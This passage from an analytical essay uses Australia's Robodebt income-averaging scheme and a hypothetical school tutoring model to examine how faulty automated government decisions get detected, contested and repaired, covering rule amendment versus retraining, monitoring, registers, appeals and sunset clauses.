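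The pilot's result was especially important because the scheme treated a failure to reply as confirmation of the debt. Human Services later reported that about 80 percent of the people who received first letters in the second half of 2016 ended up with a debt, and denied that the other 20 percent were errors. Since some of the 80 percent had not replied, the figure couldn't show how many of the debts were real.

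In early 2017, after widespread public criticism, the department made the online system easier to use, added a manual step before averaging and renamed the scheme. But it kept the assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight. Averaging still contributed to between 52 and 66 percent of debts in the financial years from 2017 to 2020.

*Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's report, estimates that the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. According to The New Daily (2023), the Federal Court ruled the Robodebt scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020. Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister, apologised as prime minister in June 2020 (APRA, *Robodebt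 Royal Commission*, 2024).

In July 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued for debts under the scheme, and was confident that these were not the only such deaths. It also found that officials had misled Cabinet in 2015 and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined six people referred by the inquiry. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues during the preparation of the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman, and cleared the other four of corruption.

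Dishonesty was only part of the explanation. Ministers had asked for the savings expected from the scheme, and an honest description of averaging would have put those savings at risk. One department had most of the legal knowledge, while the other had the software and was reluctant to share its plans. Officials also defended averaging as a long-standing practice, although they were now using it in a new way.

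Each defence of the scheme made it harder to admit the error later. By 2018 Human Services had a new head, who asked its chief lawyer whether the scheme was lawful. The lawyer said it was. The royal commission observed that frank advice then would have raised the question of why the lawyer had not given it in 2017. Replacing the person in charge wasn't enough to correct the error, because the new head depended on people who were already committed to defending the scheme.

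### Amending a rule and changing a weight

A system with adjustable weights may not be easier to repair than one with written rules. The table compares three versions of the tutoring scheme, assuming that the district has ordinary procedures and has added none specifically for software.

| | Income limit in board policy | Weights in a published points table | Weights in a trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
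| Procedure | Board vote at a public meeting | Vote by the board or a committee | An engineer retrains the model |
| Speed | Months | Weeks or months | Hours or days |
| Notice | Agenda and draft text | New table | None |
| Record | Minutes, old text and new text | Old and new tables | Saved versions, if someone keeps them |

Being able to make a repair quickly helps only when somebody wants it made. An engineer who can correct a weight in an afternoon can introduce a fault just as quickly, and parents will not hear about either change. The slower procedures let people who would be worse off after a repair object to it beforehand, including by pointing out mistakes in it.

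Slow procedures also give officials a reason to bypass them. Social Services had advised that averaging would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet stated that the government would not change how it assessed income. Human Services might have been more willing to ask for new legislation if changing the law had been quick, although Parliament might have refused. Colorado's miscoded benefit rules also showed that a formal procedure protects people only if somebody checks that the software follows the resulting rule.

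Readers can easily see which families gain from an amendment that raises the income limit from $40,000 to $45,000, but even an expert learns almost nothing from comparing two sets of 4,000 model weights. The district can make up for this by running a trial of both models on the same 1,000 pupils and publishing how many gain or lose a place, by school and group.

A sensible district might let engineers make small corrections quickly and send larger ones to the board. It could define a larger correction as one that reassigns, say, more than 10 of the 100 places. Switching the target to reading ability reassigns 40, so it would need a board vote, while retraining on a new year's records might reassign only three. An update that looked technical but reassigned 25 places would also need a vote.

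### Remedies in force by late 2026

Australia has changed some of the procedures that failed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new spending proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that Cabinet ministers receive any legal advice on that question with the proposal. It also recommended that departments be legally required to help the Ombudsman's investigations. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in March 2026 that the government had implemented the reforms to the budget process and to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman, and thought they should be enough to prevent the same kind of corruption. That judgement is about the design of the reforms, and nobody has yet pointed to a faulty scheme that they stopped.

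The royal commission was more tentative about automated decisions. It asked the government to consider a body to monitor and audit automated systems, and a common legal framework under which agencies would publish their business rules and algorithms for experts to examine. Publication would have exposed averaging sooner, but it might not have ended the scheme sooner, since the public knew about averaging by the end of 2016 and the department continued using it for almost three more years.

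Monitoring has worked better when people outside the operator see the results. The American lung committee planned to count transplants by blood type, and the count soon led to a correction. Human Services also collected evidence, from its pilot and from PwC, but its own officials could decide who saw it. Any monitoring requirement should therefore specify that the results go to someone who doesn't benefit from their being favorable.

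The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to gather data on how their products perform in use. It also requires most public authorities that use high-risk systems to register them in an EU database. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them until as late as December 2027. Even on the original timetable, they would have been in force for only four months, too short a time to show whether they lead to repairs.

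Some countries have public registers of algorithms, and the Dutch one listed Amsterdam's Smart Check. Journalists and campaigners can use a register to find out that a system exists, which is where most investigations have to begin. But the agency that uses the system usually writes the entry itself, as Amsterdam did, and has little reason to list faults.

Appeal rights helped individuals in the Robodebt years, but the scheme continued. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions rejected averaging during that time. The department could accept each loss and keep sending demands to everyone else, or try to end a case before a court ruled on averaging itself. When Masterton, a recipient, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, the department recalculated it five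 days later. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing important first-level decisions and bringing them to the attention of senior officials. An agency that loses several appeals on the same ground could also be required to either appeal to a higher court or suspend the rule, so that it could not accept the losses and keep applying the rule to others.

Setting a date for review does not guarantee that a known error will be fixed. The Ombudsman returned to Robodebt in October 2018 to check on his earlier recommendations, and his draft report had a section on whether the scheme was lawful. He removed that section after the department's head told him in March 2019 that the legal position was "not uncertain", and the scheme continued as before.

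The result might have been different if averaging had been due to end on that date unless the government showed that it was lawful and accurate. The tutoring district could likewise decide now that its model will lapse after three years unless a reading test shows that it finds at least two thirds of the pupils who can barely read. If the model failed, the district would choose pupils by its old points table until the board approved a replacement. The table may be worse than the model, so some pupils could miss out on a tutor if the model lapsed, but the people who want to keep the model would have a strong reason to repair it before the deadline.
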